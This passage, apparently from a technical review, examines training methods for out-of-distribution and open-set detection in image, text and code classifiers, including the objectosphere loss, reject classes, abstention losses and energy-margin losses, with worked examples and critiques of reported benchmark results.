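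Dhamija and colleagues don't explain the result. One possibility is that the entropic loss doesn't penalize long features for outliers, and the features of house numbers then point away from the directions in which training flattened the classifier's outputs. The objectosphere loss does penalize long outlier features, and it beat plain softmax at three of the four limits. But the table gives one figure per method, with no spread over repeated runs.

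Scaling the score by length gave the best result in every row. It did not help in the two-feature digit network, and Dhamija and colleagues report the scaled score only where it improved on the ordinary one.

### Choosing ξ and λ

The objectosphere loss has two settings that the entropic loss does not, $\xi$ and $\lambda$. Dhamija and colleagues recommend holding out some outlier classes to choose them. A developer trains on half of the outlier classes with several combinations of values, then picks the pair that works best on the other half. The held-out classes simulate new kinds of input, but each combination requires another training run.

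Published values of $\xi$ vary widely and do not transfer easily. Doubling every feature and halving the last layer's weights leaves the logits unchanged, so a feature length of 50 has no fixed meaning. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025), which uses the loss to separate targets from look-alike objects, recommends a higher $\xi$ for a wider separation. Dhamija and colleagues are more cautious, because a higher $\xi$ tends to lengthen the features of unknown inputs as well.

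van den Bergh and colleagues tried nine combinations on each of three ImageNet tasks. They settled on $\lambda=0.001$ every time, but on a $\xi$ of 30, 20 and 10. Both 30 and 10 were at the edge of the range they searched, so better values may lie outside it.

The meaning of $\xi$ also changes between papers. Van den Bergh and colleagues replace the penalty on in-distribution inputs with $\max(\xi-\|F(x)\|^2,0)$, so their $\xi=10$ requires a length of only about 3.2. The original penalty has its largest gradient for the shortest vectors, and the gradient shrinks as their length approaches $\xi$. The altered penalty has a gradient proportional to the length, so it almost disappears near zero, where in-distribution vectors are furthest from the required length.

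Results also depend on random initialisation. In the digit experiment, the entropic loss matched or beat the objectosphere loss for some starting weights. Dhamija and colleagues suspect this happens because the feature space is two-dimensional, and the geometry supports that explanation. With ten weight vectors in a plane and no biases, normally only the zero vector gives equal logits, so it is already the only minimum of the entropic loss for unknown inputs.

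van den Bergh and colleagues repeated a small CIFAR experiment five times, with different randomly chosen classes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the correct classification rate was 65.5% for the objectosphere loss and 57.4% for outlier exposure, but the standard deviations were 14.8 and 17.3 points. A single run at such a strict limit says little about which loss is better.

### Chemicals and faces

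The most impressive later result comes from chemistry. Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues (2021), in *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach*, trained a network to identify 20 amino acids from the light they scatter. Ten other chemicals served as outliers, and another ten appeared only in the test. All the methods classified the amino acids with about 99.97% accuracy, but they differed in how well they rejected the new chemicals:

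| Training | Confidence cutoff | New chemicals accepted | Amino acids left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.99 | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Entropic open-set | 0.93 | 0% | 2.37% |
| Objectosphere | 0.91 | 0% | 0.26% |

These conditions were favourable. The samples were pure crystals, and each Raman map contained 10,000 spectra from a square 50 micrometres wide, so training and test spectra of a chemical may have been very similar. Balytskyi and colleagues also tuned the length settings to minimise undecided amino acids, and they describe only a training set and a test set. Mixtures and noisy spectra would be a harder test, but they leave these for future work. They used the altered length penalty, so the result isn't quite a test of the original loss.

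Faces were more difficult. In *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on top of existing face-recognition features to identify people on a watchlist. They compared faces by the angle between feature vectors, which ignores the vectors' length, so the objectosphere loss could help only by changing their direction. The figures below are the shares of watchlist faces correctly identified when the system may raise a false alarm for 1% of strangers. All use features from ArcFace, a face-recognition network.

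| Method | UCCS (campus photographs) | IJB-C (mixed-quality images) |
|---|---|---|
| Original features, no added network | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| Reject class | 67.1% | 38.8% |
| Entropic open-set | 71.3% | 69.2% |
| Objectosphere | 72.4% | 54.0% |

The outliers for UCCS came from the same campus cameras as the known faces. For IJB-C they came from LFW, a collection of mostly sharp, front-facing portraits, and every loss did worse than using the original features unchanged. The objectosphere loss also scored 15 points lower than the entropic loss. Vareto and colleagues found that the sharp LFW portraits had longer features than the IJB-C images, so length partly reflects image quality. This is a problem for the objectosphere loss, which treats short features as a sign of an unknown person, because a blurred photograph of someone on the watchlist may also have short features.

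When Vareto and colleagues took the outliers from IJB-C itself, the entropic and objectosphere losses performed substantially better. But those outliers included people who also appeared as strangers in the test, an advantage a real watchlist system would rarely have. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) also describes the need for carefully selected outliers as a drawback of both losses.

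Shrinking the features of every outlier can also be a problem if the system is meant to learn new classes later. *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* (2019) points out that unknown classes become hard to tell apart once all their features lie close to zero. *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data* (2025) combines the objectosphere loss with two others that group features by class, but the grouping is meant to tighten the known classes and separate them from unknown objects.

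### When outliers look like a known class

Dhamija and colleagues found that outliers resembling the known classes gave the best protection. Van den Bergh and colleagues show that such outliers can also worsen performance on the known classes they resemble. They trained digit classifiers with the letters a to m as outliers, which include "i" and "l", both easily mistaken for a 1. At the operating threshold, classifiers with plain training accepted and correctly classified 94.1% to 97.6% of the 1s, depending on the score. With outlier exposure the range was 65.7% to 86.6%, and with the objectosphere loss it was 58.1% to 88.7%. With both losses, the rate stayed above 96% on the digits other than 1 and 9, so an average over all ten digits would mostly hide this drop.

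They call the cause magnitude collapse. If the network cannot distinguish a 1 from an "l", it cannot shorten the features of one without shortening those of the other. With equal numbers of each and a shared feature length $r$, the original length penalties add up to $\lambda[(\xi-r)^2+r^2]$, and this sum is smallest at $r=\xi/2$. In the altered version, the sum is $\lambda[(\xi-r^2)+r^2]=\lambda\xi$ whenever $r^2$ is below $\xi$. This sum does not depend on $r$, so the penalties do not keep the features of the 1s from collapsing. The original loss might therefore do better than these results suggest, but outlier exposure has no length penalty and its features collapsed too.

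On ImageNet the average effect was smaller and depended on the score. van den Bergh and colleagues measured the area under the curve of correct classification rate against false positive rate. On the hardest of their three tasks, where known classes and outliers were very similar, the maximum softmax probability gave an area of 78.1% for both plain training and the objectosphere loss. PostMax, which divides the logits by feature length, gave 78.9% for plain training and 76.9% for the objectosphere loss. PostMax assumes that unknown inputs have longer features, but the objectosphere loss trains the network to give them shorter ones, so a poor match is unsurprising. Multiplying by the length instead did not remove the harm.

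Bisgin and colleagues earlier reported that the entropic loss improved almost every scoring method on the same three tasks, although most methods still did poorly on unknown classes absent from training. The newer results partly agree. On the middle task, with the maximum softmax probability as the score, the area rose from 64.9% for plain training to 66.9% for outlier exposure and 67.8% for the objectosphere loss.

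van den Bergh and colleagues recommend a reject class to avoid magnitude collapse, because the network then needs long features to recognise outliers confidently as well. With PostMax on the hardest task, it raised the area to 79.7%. It did not fully protect the digit 1, however, whose correct classification rate ranged from 67.0% to 94.8% depending on the score.

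## Adding a reject class

The uniform-target, entropic and objectosphere losses all keep the network's $K$ outputs and train it to have no confidence in any of them when it meets an outlier. A reject class gives outliers an output of their own. The network gets one more logit, $z_{K+1}$, and the softmax runs over all $K+1$:

$$\hat p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Training treats every auxiliary outlier as an example of class $K+1$, so the penalty is ordinary cross-entropy, $L_{out}(x')=-\log\hat p_{K+1}(x')$. Its gradient is $\hat p_k$ with respect to each known-class logit and $\hat p_{K+1}-1$ with respect to the reject logit. Labelled examples of the known classes go through the same softmax, so they push the reject logit down.

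If the outlier with logits (10, 0, 0) has a reject logit of 0, its reject probability is 1 in 22,029, the loss is about 10, and the gradient is about (1, 0, 0, −1). Gradient descent therefore lowers the first logit, raises the reject logit, and barely changes the other two. With uniform targets, the gradient for the same outlier was (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), so gradient descent lowers the first logit and raises the second and third until all three are equal.

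Suppose training moves this outlier's logits to (4, 0, 0, 10). The reject probability is now 0.997 and the loss is 0.003, although class 1 still holds 96% of the probability assigned to the known classes. Under uniform targets, known-class logits of (4, 0, 0) would give a loss of 2.70, and the minimum is 1.10. So with a reject class, an outlier that resembles a truck can keep a high truck logit. But it also has to match a single learned "other" category, which may include images as different as chest X-rays, static and photographs of food.

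The reject probability can also be written with the energy $E$ of the $K$ known-class logits:

$$\hat p_{K+1}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{K+1}(x)+E(x))}}$$

Training can lower the loss on an outlier by raising its energy, computed over the known classes, or just by raising the reject logit. Logits of (10, 0, 0, 20), with the reject logit last, give a reject probability of 0.99995, but the energy is still about −10. A developer who trains a reject class and then scores inputs by that energy could miss outliers that the network has learned to reject.

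### From a fixed logit to a learned one

Dhamija and colleagues trace the idea to Matan and colleagues, who in 1990 added a constant $\alpha$ to the softmax:

$$\hat p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{e^{\alpha}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The constant acts as the logit of an extra output that training never adjusts. With $\alpha=5$, logits of (0, 0, 0) give each class a probability of 0.7% and leave 98% for "none of the above", while logits of (10, 10, 10) give each class 33%. A plain softmax would give each class 33% in both cases. Labelled examples have a higher loss when their logits are below $\alpha$, so training tends to give familiar inputs logits above $\alpha$. The method needs no outliers for training, but it barely changes the result for the (10, 0, 0) outlier, which still has a top probability of 0.993 because its largest logit is well above 5.

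A reject class replaces the constant with a logit that the network computes for each input. Reject classes have long been standard in object detection, where one part of a network proposes regions of an image and another discards those that contain nothing of interest. Dhamija and colleagues think this success may be misleading. A reject class works if the outliers met in use look enough like those in training, and the researchers argue that detection benchmarks such as PASCAL and MS-COCO are built in a way that ensures they do.

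Dhamija and colleagues object that a reject class forces all outliers to share one region of feature space. This is true of the network's last layer. The reject logit is largest in a convex region, so if two feature vectors are in it, every point on the line between them is too. That is a tight constraint when the network has only two features. When they plotted the features of such a network trained on digits, most of the unfamiliar Devanagari characters landed in the reject region, but many lay on top of the digits. I expect the constraint to matter less with hundreds of features, because there is far more room and the earlier layers can bring very different images together.

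### The abstention-class baseline

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) answer the geometric objection with experiments in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*. They call the extra output an abstention class. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained it on 100,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, then flagged any test input whose reject probability exceeded a threshold. The table gives the share of in-distribution images falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. For the reject class, it also gives the standard deviation over five runs.

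| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, reject class | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, reject class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.8% | 2.0% (0.7) | 42.9% | 40.5% (12.0) |
| LSUN | 12.1% | 0.1% (0.1) | 57.5% | 9.3% (4.6) |
| Places365 | 17.3% | 0.2% (0.1) | 49.8% | 23.4% (5.3) |
| Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.1% (0.1) | 12.1% | 13.3% (14.7) |

The gains on scene photographs are large, but the comparison isn't controlled. Thulasidasan and colleagues took the outlier exposure figures from the original paper, so any difference in training or image preparation contributes to the gap.

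The results on text are more mixed. With sentences from WikiText-2 as outliers, the reject class did better than outlier exposure on all five test sets for the newsgroup classifier. For the SST classifier of film reviews, it lowered the false-alarm rate from 32.6% to 0.7% on IMDB and from 11.3% to 0.06% on Yelp, but raised it from 33.0% to 70.9% on image captions (Multi30K) and from 17.1% to 31.6% on sentences from a translation dataset (WMT16).

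The IMDB figure is odd, because IMDB also consists of film reviews. A detector that separates film reviews from film reviews almost perfectly has probably learned something other than subject matter. Length is one candidate, since IMDB and Yelp hold whole reviews and the captions are single sentences. (A further table in the paper, comparing the reject class with methods for estimating uncertainty on SST, repeats the false-alarm rates for CIFAR-10 digit for digit, so it is best ignored.)

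Thulasidasan and colleagues present not having to tune a loss weight as an advantage. Their formula averages the loss over labelled examples and outliers separately and gives the two averages equal weight, which amounts to $\lambda=1$. If a developer instead takes one average over all the examples, the outliers' weight depends on how many there are, so choosing that number still means choosing a weight.

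### NTOM, ATOM and harder outliers

Chen, Li and colleagues (*ATOM*, 2020) kept the reject class but changed which outliers the network trains on. They noticed that a network soon rejects most random outliers with near certainty, and those outliers then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Before each epoch, they drew 400,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images and sorted them by the network's current reject probability, lowest first. They skipped a fraction $q$ of the list and trained on the next 100,000.

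The method skips the images with the lowest reject probabilities because they are often really in-distribution. CIFAR is a labelled subset of Tiny Images, and near-duplicates remain even after a developer removes the exact copies. Chen and colleagues used a validation set to choose $q$, selecting 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. There is no such overlap when the known classes are house numbers, and skipping nothing worked best in that case.

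They call this version NTOM. ATOM adds adversarial training. For half of each batch of outliers, an algorithm changes the pixels very slightly to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network trains on the altered images. The table below shows FPR95 averaged over six test sets. In the last column, an attacker has altered the test outliers in a similar way.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, attacked |
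|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 49.2% | 99.9% |
| Reject class, random outliers, adversarial | 2.7% | 51.5% | 44.3% |
| NTOM (reject class, selected outliers) | 1.9% | 36.9% | 99.9% |
| ATOM (selected outliers, adversarial) | 1.7% | 32.3% | 20.6% |

A reject class evidently gives no protection against a deliberate attack unless training includes one. On ordinary outliers for CIFAR-100, the reject class with random outliers did slightly worse than outlier exposure, so most of the gain came from selection. The table has no plain reject class with neither selection nor adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much the extra output contributes by itself. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Changing the source of the outliers made a larger difference than most of these choices. ATOM's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell to 15.5% when ImageNet crops replaced Tiny Images.

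### Two scores and a built-in rule

A network with a reject class offers two natural scores for the abstention rule:

$$S(x)=1-\hat p_{K+1}(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad S(x)=\max_{k\le K}\hat p_k(x)$$

The largest known-class probability and one minus the reject probability can rank inputs differently. Suppose one input is ambiguous between two known classes, with probabilities (0.45, 0.43, 0.02, 0.10), where the reject class is last, and another has (0.70, 0, 0, 0.30). One minus the reject probability gives 0.90 and 0.70, so the first input looks more familiar. The largest known-class probability gives 0.45 and 0.70, which reverses the order. Thulasidasan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used the reject probability. Comparing the ideal values of the two scores shows when each is preferable.

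When the system answers, it picks the most probable of the $K$ known classes, whichever score sets the threshold. It may therefore abstain at a reject probability of 0.2, even if a known class has a probability of 0.7.

The architecture also allows a rule with no threshold at all, which is to abstain whenever the reject class has the largest of the $K+1$ probabilities. Let $m$ be the top known-class probability after the reject class has been left out and the rest rescaled to sum to 1. The reject class wins when

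$$\hat p_{K+1}(x)>\frac{m}{1+m}$$

For an input that could only belong to one known class, $m=1$ and the reject probability has to exceed 0.5. If ten known classes are equally likely, $m=0.1$ and the reject probability only has to exceed about 0.09. This rule makes the classifier abstain more readily on ambiguous inputs, which is often sensible, but the developer can't control how often it abstains.

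Chen and colleagues tested ROWL, which combines the rule with adversarial training. It accepted 25.0% of the outliers on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on CIFAR-100. Since its score takes only two values, its AUROC implies that it rejected about 1.0% and 0.6% of familiar images, respectively. The usual test allows a detector to reject 5% of them, but ROWL has no threshold that could be adjusted to make it stricter. It probably also did worse because it was trained on few outliers. Chen and colleagues gave it only 500 for CIFAR-100, to keep the classes balanced.

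### Several reject classes

A developer can add several reject classes if one region of feature space is too small for every outlier. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) first trained a classifier normally, then added five reject classes for CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100 and continued training with outliers. The outliers had no labels, so they assigned labels using the network's predictions. If the most probable class for an outlier was a reject class, that class became its label for the current pass; otherwise, the outlier got a random reject class. At test time, the outlier score is the sum of the reject-class probabilities.

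*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) suggests that the random labels help to separate out in-distribution images hidden among the unlabelled ones, because such images get a different reject label each time. The gradient gives little support for this, because on each known-class logit it is $\hat p_k$ whichever reject class is the target. The classifier's confidence that a hidden truck image is a "truck" therefore falls at the same rate as it would with a fixed label. The random labels only change how the remaining probability is divided among the reject classes.

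Mohseni and colleagues report an average AUROC 1.8 points higher than outlier exposure for CIFAR-10 and 6.9 points higher for CIFAR-100. The gain was smallest where the outliers most resembled the known classes. For the CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 77.5% to 77.7%, and for the CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, the false-alarm rate rose from 26.6% to 30.1%. They averaged over ten runs but used a single trained model, so the averages don't measure variation between trainings.

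When Chen and colleagues trained both methods on a different network and tested them on a partly different set of outliers, the advantage shrank to 0.2 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for CIFAR-100. The method also took 14 hours to train, compared with 5 for outlier exposure. The number of reject classes must also be tuned, and Mohseni and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number that detected outliers best.

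Some fields have real labels for their outliers. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, 2021) used 14,427 skin cases from clinics in California and Hawaii. Twenty-six common conditions made up about 80% of the cases. Another 199 conditions were too rare to classify individually, and some had only a single case. Guha Roy and colleagues divided the rare conditions among training, validition and test sets so that none appeared in more than one set, and gave each rare condition in the training set its own output.

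Their loss has a fine term, which is cross-entropy on the exact condition, and a coarse term, which uses the summed probability of all the rare conditions and concerns only whether the condition is common or rare. Suppose a case of a rare condition gets a probability of 0.4 for eczema and 0.2 for each of three rare conditions, one of them correct. The fine loss is 1.61, because the correct condition has only 0.2, but the coarse loss is 0.51, because the rare conditions add up to 0.6. At test time, choosing the most probable condition would give "eczema", while a threshold of 0.5 on the summed probability would send the case to a dermatologist.

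Guha Roy and colleagues report that this loss detected unseen conditions better than other methods trained on the same outliers. The task is harder than most benchmarks because every image shows human skin, so the network cannot rely on differences between collections of photographs. They point out that the task may be too hard in one respect, since a clinic would also see some of the rare conditions the network had trained on.

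### A separate in-or-out output

A reject class competes with the known classes in one softmax. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an alternative in which the $K$ class logits keep their own softmax, and one further output, $d(x)$, estimates whether the input is in-distribution:

$$\hat p(i|x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d(x)}}$$

Labelled examples train both parts. Outliers train only the new output, through the penalty $-\log(1-\hat p(i|x'))$. The two parts share every layer except the last.

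For the (10, 0, 0) outlier with $d=0$, the loss is 0.69. Its gradient is 0.5 on $d$ and zero on all three class logits, so training on this outlier doesn't directly lower the classifier's confidence, which may stay at 0.99991 however well the new output learns to separate inliers from outliers. The system therefore has to use the new output at test time, either by itself or multiplied by the top class probability. If $\hat p(i|x)$ for this outlier falls to 0.01, the product also falls to about 0.01.

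A classifier with a reject class makes the same two estimates, but its outputs are tied together. Its equivalent of $d$ is $-E-z_{K+1}$, which includes the class logits, so training on any outlier also changes them. Separating the outputs is useful when labels are scarce, because unlabeled in-distribution images can still help train the in-or-out output. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that separate outputs did better than outlier exposure when only a tenth of the in-distribution images had labels.

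They also trained the in-or-out detector and the classifier as two separate networks to test whether sharing a network matters. The figures are FPR95 averaged over the test sets.

| Score | CIFAR-10, separate | CIFAR-10, shared | CIFAR-100, separate | CIFAR-100, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-or-out output alone | 23.5% | 19.6% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| Combined with the classifier | 21.4% | 16.1% | 41.9% | 33.1% |

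Accuracy rose slightly when the classifier and detector shared a network, from 95.2% to 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 77.4% on CIFAR-100. Most of the improvement in the combined score seems to have come from a better in-or-out output. When Bitterwolf and colleagues paired that output from the shared network with the separately trained classifier, FPR95 was 16.0% on CIFAR-10 and 33.4% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as for the shared network alone. Learning to classify the images apparently gives the detector useful features, so training the two together is better than training a separate detector.

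### The same architecture trained on the cost of errors

Research on learning with abstention also uses $K+1$ outputs, and papers in both fields call the extra one an abstention or rejection class. But training for abstention uses no outliers. Instead, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and a fixed $c$ between 0 and 1 for abstaining. The system abstains when the extra output has the highest score.

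This cost changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, and researchers train on a smoother surrogate loss instead. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, credits a cross-entropy version to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). For an example with label $y$ it is

$$L(x,y)=-\log\hat p_y(x)-(1-c)\log\hat p_{K+1}(x)$$

Each labelled example thus counts as a full example of its own class and as a partial example of the rejection class. If the true probability of class $k$ at $x$ is $\eta_k$, the average loss is smallest when

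$$\hat p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{2-c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\hat p_{K+1}=\frac{1-c}{2-c}$$

With $c=0.2$, the ideal rejection output is 0.44. A top class with a true probability of 0.9 has an output of 0.50, so the system answers, but one with a true probability of 0.7 has an output of 0.39, so the system abstains. In general, the system abstains when the top class has a true probability below $1-c$, which is exactly when answering has a higher expected loss than abstaining.

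Ideally, then, the rejection output is the same for every input. It is a threshold that the known classes have to exceed. It does not estimate the chance of an error or the chance that the input is an outlier, so checking its calibration against observed frequencies would make no sense. A developer could try to recover the class probabilities by multiplying the other outputs by $2-c$, but a real network will not reach the ideal exactly, so the results can exceed 1. With $c=0.2$, for example, an output of 0.7 would become 1.26.

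A related problem arises when the system hands difficult inputs to an expert. The corresponding loss counts an example toward the extra output only if the expert got it right. If the expert is right with probability $q$, the ideal extra output is $q/(1+q)$, so the estimate of $q$ is $\hat p_{K+1}/(1-\hat p_{K+1})$. An extra output of 0.6 would give an estimate of 1.5, which is not a valid probability. Mao notes that Cao, Mozannar and colleagues proposed an asymmetric softmax in 2023 that can give a valid estimate. There is less evidence than theory on how well calibrated such outputs are in trained networks.

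Mao's main results concern whether minimising the surrogate loss also minimises the abstention cost. Bayes-consistency, an older guarantee, ensures this in the limit if training can choose among all possible functions. Mao proves bounds for the functions that a given kind of model can represent. These bounds limit how far the abstention cost can be from the best achievable with those functions, given how far the surrogate loss is from its own best value. Mao covers joint training of the classifier and rejection score, and a two-stage method that trains the classifier first with ordinary cross-entropy, which suits a developer who already has a trained classifier.

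Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, whose work Mao builds on, argue that a confidence threshold, though much simpler than a learned rejection score, is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one. A learned rejector can compensate where the classifier's confidence is wrong.

The bounds apply to inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A digit classifier trained this way may learn to reject a smudged 4 because it misclassifies some smudged digits during training. It never trains on photographs, and if a photograph produces logits of (10, 0, 0, 0), the classifier will predict class 1.

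## Setting margins on the energy score

Uniform targets don't constrain the common level of an outlier's logits, but the energy depends on it. Subtracting 5 from each logit of the (10, 0, 0) outlier gives (5, −5, −5), which leaves the top probability at 0.99991 but raises the energy from −10 to −5. $K$ logits contain $K-1$ independent differences, which determine the class probabilities, and one level, which training can use to mark an input as familiar or unfamiliar.

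Liu and colleagues express the connection between the two scores as an identity:

$$\log\max_k \hat p_k(x)=E(x)+\max_k z_k(x)$$

For the outlier, the terms on the right are −10.00009 and 10, which add to −0.00009. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a larger top logit, so the two terms move in opposite directions and the overall level of the logits cancels out of the softmax score.

Ordinary training affects the energy only as a by-product. Liu and colleagues argue that it lowers the energy of labelled examples, but this depends on whether the classifier is right. Suppose the classifier gives an example probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for three classes. A small gradient step on the logits lowers the energy if the first class is correct, and raises it about nine times as fast if either of the others is correct. Liu and colleagues therefore add a loss that acts on the energy directly.

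### Two bounds

The energy-margin loss has a low bound $m_{in}$ for in-distribution inputs and a higher bound $m_{out}$ for outliers. Each term is a squared hinge, meaning that it is zero on one side of its bound and grows with the square of the distance on the other:

$$L_{energy}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim in}\left[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{in})^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim out}\left[\max(0,\,m_{out}-E(x'))^2\right]$$

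With $m_{out}=-5$, the (10, 0, 0) outlier has an energy of about −10 and a penalty of 25. The derivative of the energy with respect to logit $k$ is $-\hat p_k$, so the derivative of the penalty is $2(m_{out}-E)\hat p_k$. Here the penalty's gradient is about (10, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0) after applying the loss weight of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used. Uniform targets gave a gradient of (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) before weighting, which sums to zero. The gradient of the energy penalty on an outlier has no negative components, so this penalty only lowers logits.

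If only the first logit changed, it would fall to about 4.99, where the energy reaches −5 and the penalty reaches zero. The top probability would still be 0.987. A system trained this way therefore has to threshold the energy, because the maximum softmax probability may be almost as high as before. Equal logits of (10, 10, 10) already minimize the uniform-target loss, but their energy is −11.10, so the energy penalty is about 37 and pushes all three logits down.

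A labelled photograph with logits (10, 0, 0) needs the opposite correction. With $m_{in}=-23$, its penalty is 169 and its weighted gradient is (−2.6, 0, 0), so a gradient descent step raises its top logit.

Each penalty and its gradient are zero once the energy is on the correct side of its bound, so outliers with energies of −4 and +40 both have no penalty. This limit is necessary because energy has no upper limit, and if the loss kept falling as outlier energies rose, training could push their logits towards minus infinity indefinitely. Squaring the distance to the bound makes the gradient shrink gradually near it instead of dropping abruptly to zero. Liu and colleagues summarise the loss as penalising energies between the two bounds, but this omits the worst cases, which fall outside that range. An outlier at −30, for example, has a penalty of 625.

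They also tried a single relative margin, $\max(0,\,E(x)-E(x')+m)$, which only requires an outlier's energy to exceed a familiar input's by $m$. The difference could settle, but the energies themselves did not, because the free constant can shift both without changing either loss. With $m=18$, energies of −23 and −5 satisfy the condition, and so do −1,023 and −1,005, with the same classification loss. A threshold that works after one epoch might then accept everything after the next. With two fixed bounds, an outlier at −1,005 would have a penalty of a million.

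### The original experiment

Liu and colleagues took a WideResNet already trained to classify CIFAR images and fine-tuned it for 10 epochs. Each batch contained 128 labelled images and 256 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. The learning rate began at 0.001, and fine-tuning took about six minutes on one GPU. They fine-tuned the outlier exposure baseline with the same data, learning rate and batch size. The table gives FPR95 averaged over six test sets, first for ordinary networks with two scores and then for the fine-tuned ones.

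| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum softmax probability | 51.04% | 80.41% | 22.52% |
| Ordinary, energy | 33.01% | 73.60% | 13.83% |
| Outlier exposure | 8.53% | 58.10% | 4.03% |
| Energy-margin loss | 3.32% | 47.55% | 2.45% |

More than half of the 10.55-point average gain on CIFAR-100 came from one test set, house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. The mean gain on the other five was 5.3 points. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, with a fixed random seed. They averaged over ten random batches of test images, but this doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

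The comparison is also confounded because the last two rows differ in both the loss and the score. The outlier exposure network used the maximum softmax probability as its score, while the energy-trained network used energy. Energy already beat the softmax score on the untouched network, and Wan and colleagues found that it can help after uniform-target training too, so some of the advantage may come from the score. Independent retests with matched training are a better guide to the effect of the loss.

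Training on outliers did not always give the best results either. Liu and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages and requires no fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, it beat the energy-margin loss on three of the six test sets, including resized LSUN scenes, where its FPR95 was 21.2% compared with 64.8%. But it did far worse on Places365 and cropped LSUN scenes.

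With CIFAR-100 images as a closer kind of outlier, energy training raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.94. It had little effect on classification error, which fell from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 (the paper's text gives 4.98%) and rose from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure gave error rates of 5.32% on CIFAR-10 and 24.30% on CIFAR-100.

### Choosing the bounds

The best bounds in this experiment were $m_{in}=-23$ and $m_{out}=-5$ for CIFAR-10, and $m_{in}=-27$ and $m_{out}=-5$ for CIFAR-100. The paper's main text swaps the two search ranges, listing −3, −5 and −7 for $m_{in}$ and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for $m_{out}$. The appendix has the bounds in the right order.

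Liu and colleagues' example photograph from CIFAR-10 has an energy of −11.19, and their example house number has −7.11. With the correct CIFAR-10 bounds, the penalties are about 139 for the photograph and 4.5 for the house number. If the bounds are swapped by mistake, both penalties are zero, because −11.19 is already below −5 and −7.11 is already above −23. The loss would then do nothing to separate the two overlapping groups.

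*Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (Bui and Yu, 2021) repeats the swapped ranges for networks that classify computer programs. Their implementation probably used the right order, since FPR95 fell to 0.00% for three of the four classifiers while accuracy hardly changed. However, the test outliers came from the same collection as the training outliers, so the networks may have learned only to tell two collections apart. Bui and Yu also don't compare their results with outlier exposure.

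In a second task, naming methods in Java code, Bui and Yu set an energy threshold of −15.82 and applied it to software projects absent from training. It flagged 64% of their methods, which could surprise a developer because these were supposed to be in-distribution. Most of the flagged methods do seem to have been hard for the network, however. Removing them raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) to 74.4%, while removing the same share at random gave about 44.3%.

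Liu and colleagues suggest searching for the margins around the pre-trained network's mean energies on in-distribution inputs and auxiliary outliers. A developer can measure both means, using held-out data for the in-distribution one, then try a few values of $m_{in}$ around the first and of $m_{out}$ around the second. Each pair needs a separate short fine-tuning run. The developer then keeps the pair with the lowest FPR95 on validation outliers, which should not come from the test sets. Liu and colleagues used the same validation data as Hendrycks and colleagues, who made artificial outliers for this purpose.

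The outlier bound, $m_{out}$, seems to need less care. Liu and colleagues found that performance was not very sensitive to it within the range they tried, but that setting $m_{in}$ too low could make optimisation difficult and detection worse. Even so, the best $m_{in}$ for CIFAR-100 was the lowest they searched, so a lower value might have done better.

Bounds may carry over between similar tasks. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the same CIFAR bounds when they used ResNet-18 instead of WideResNet. For a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, they used −12 and −6.

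### When the bounds do not suit the logits

The size of the energy depends partly on the number of classes. If all the logits are zero, the energy is $-\log K$, which is −2.3 for ten classes and −6.9 for a thousand. With $m_{out}=-5$, a thousand-class network would incur a penalty on an outlier even if every logit were zero. It could avoid the penalty by lowering every logit to about −1.9, but there is no reason to think that a bound tuned on ten classes is right for a thousand.

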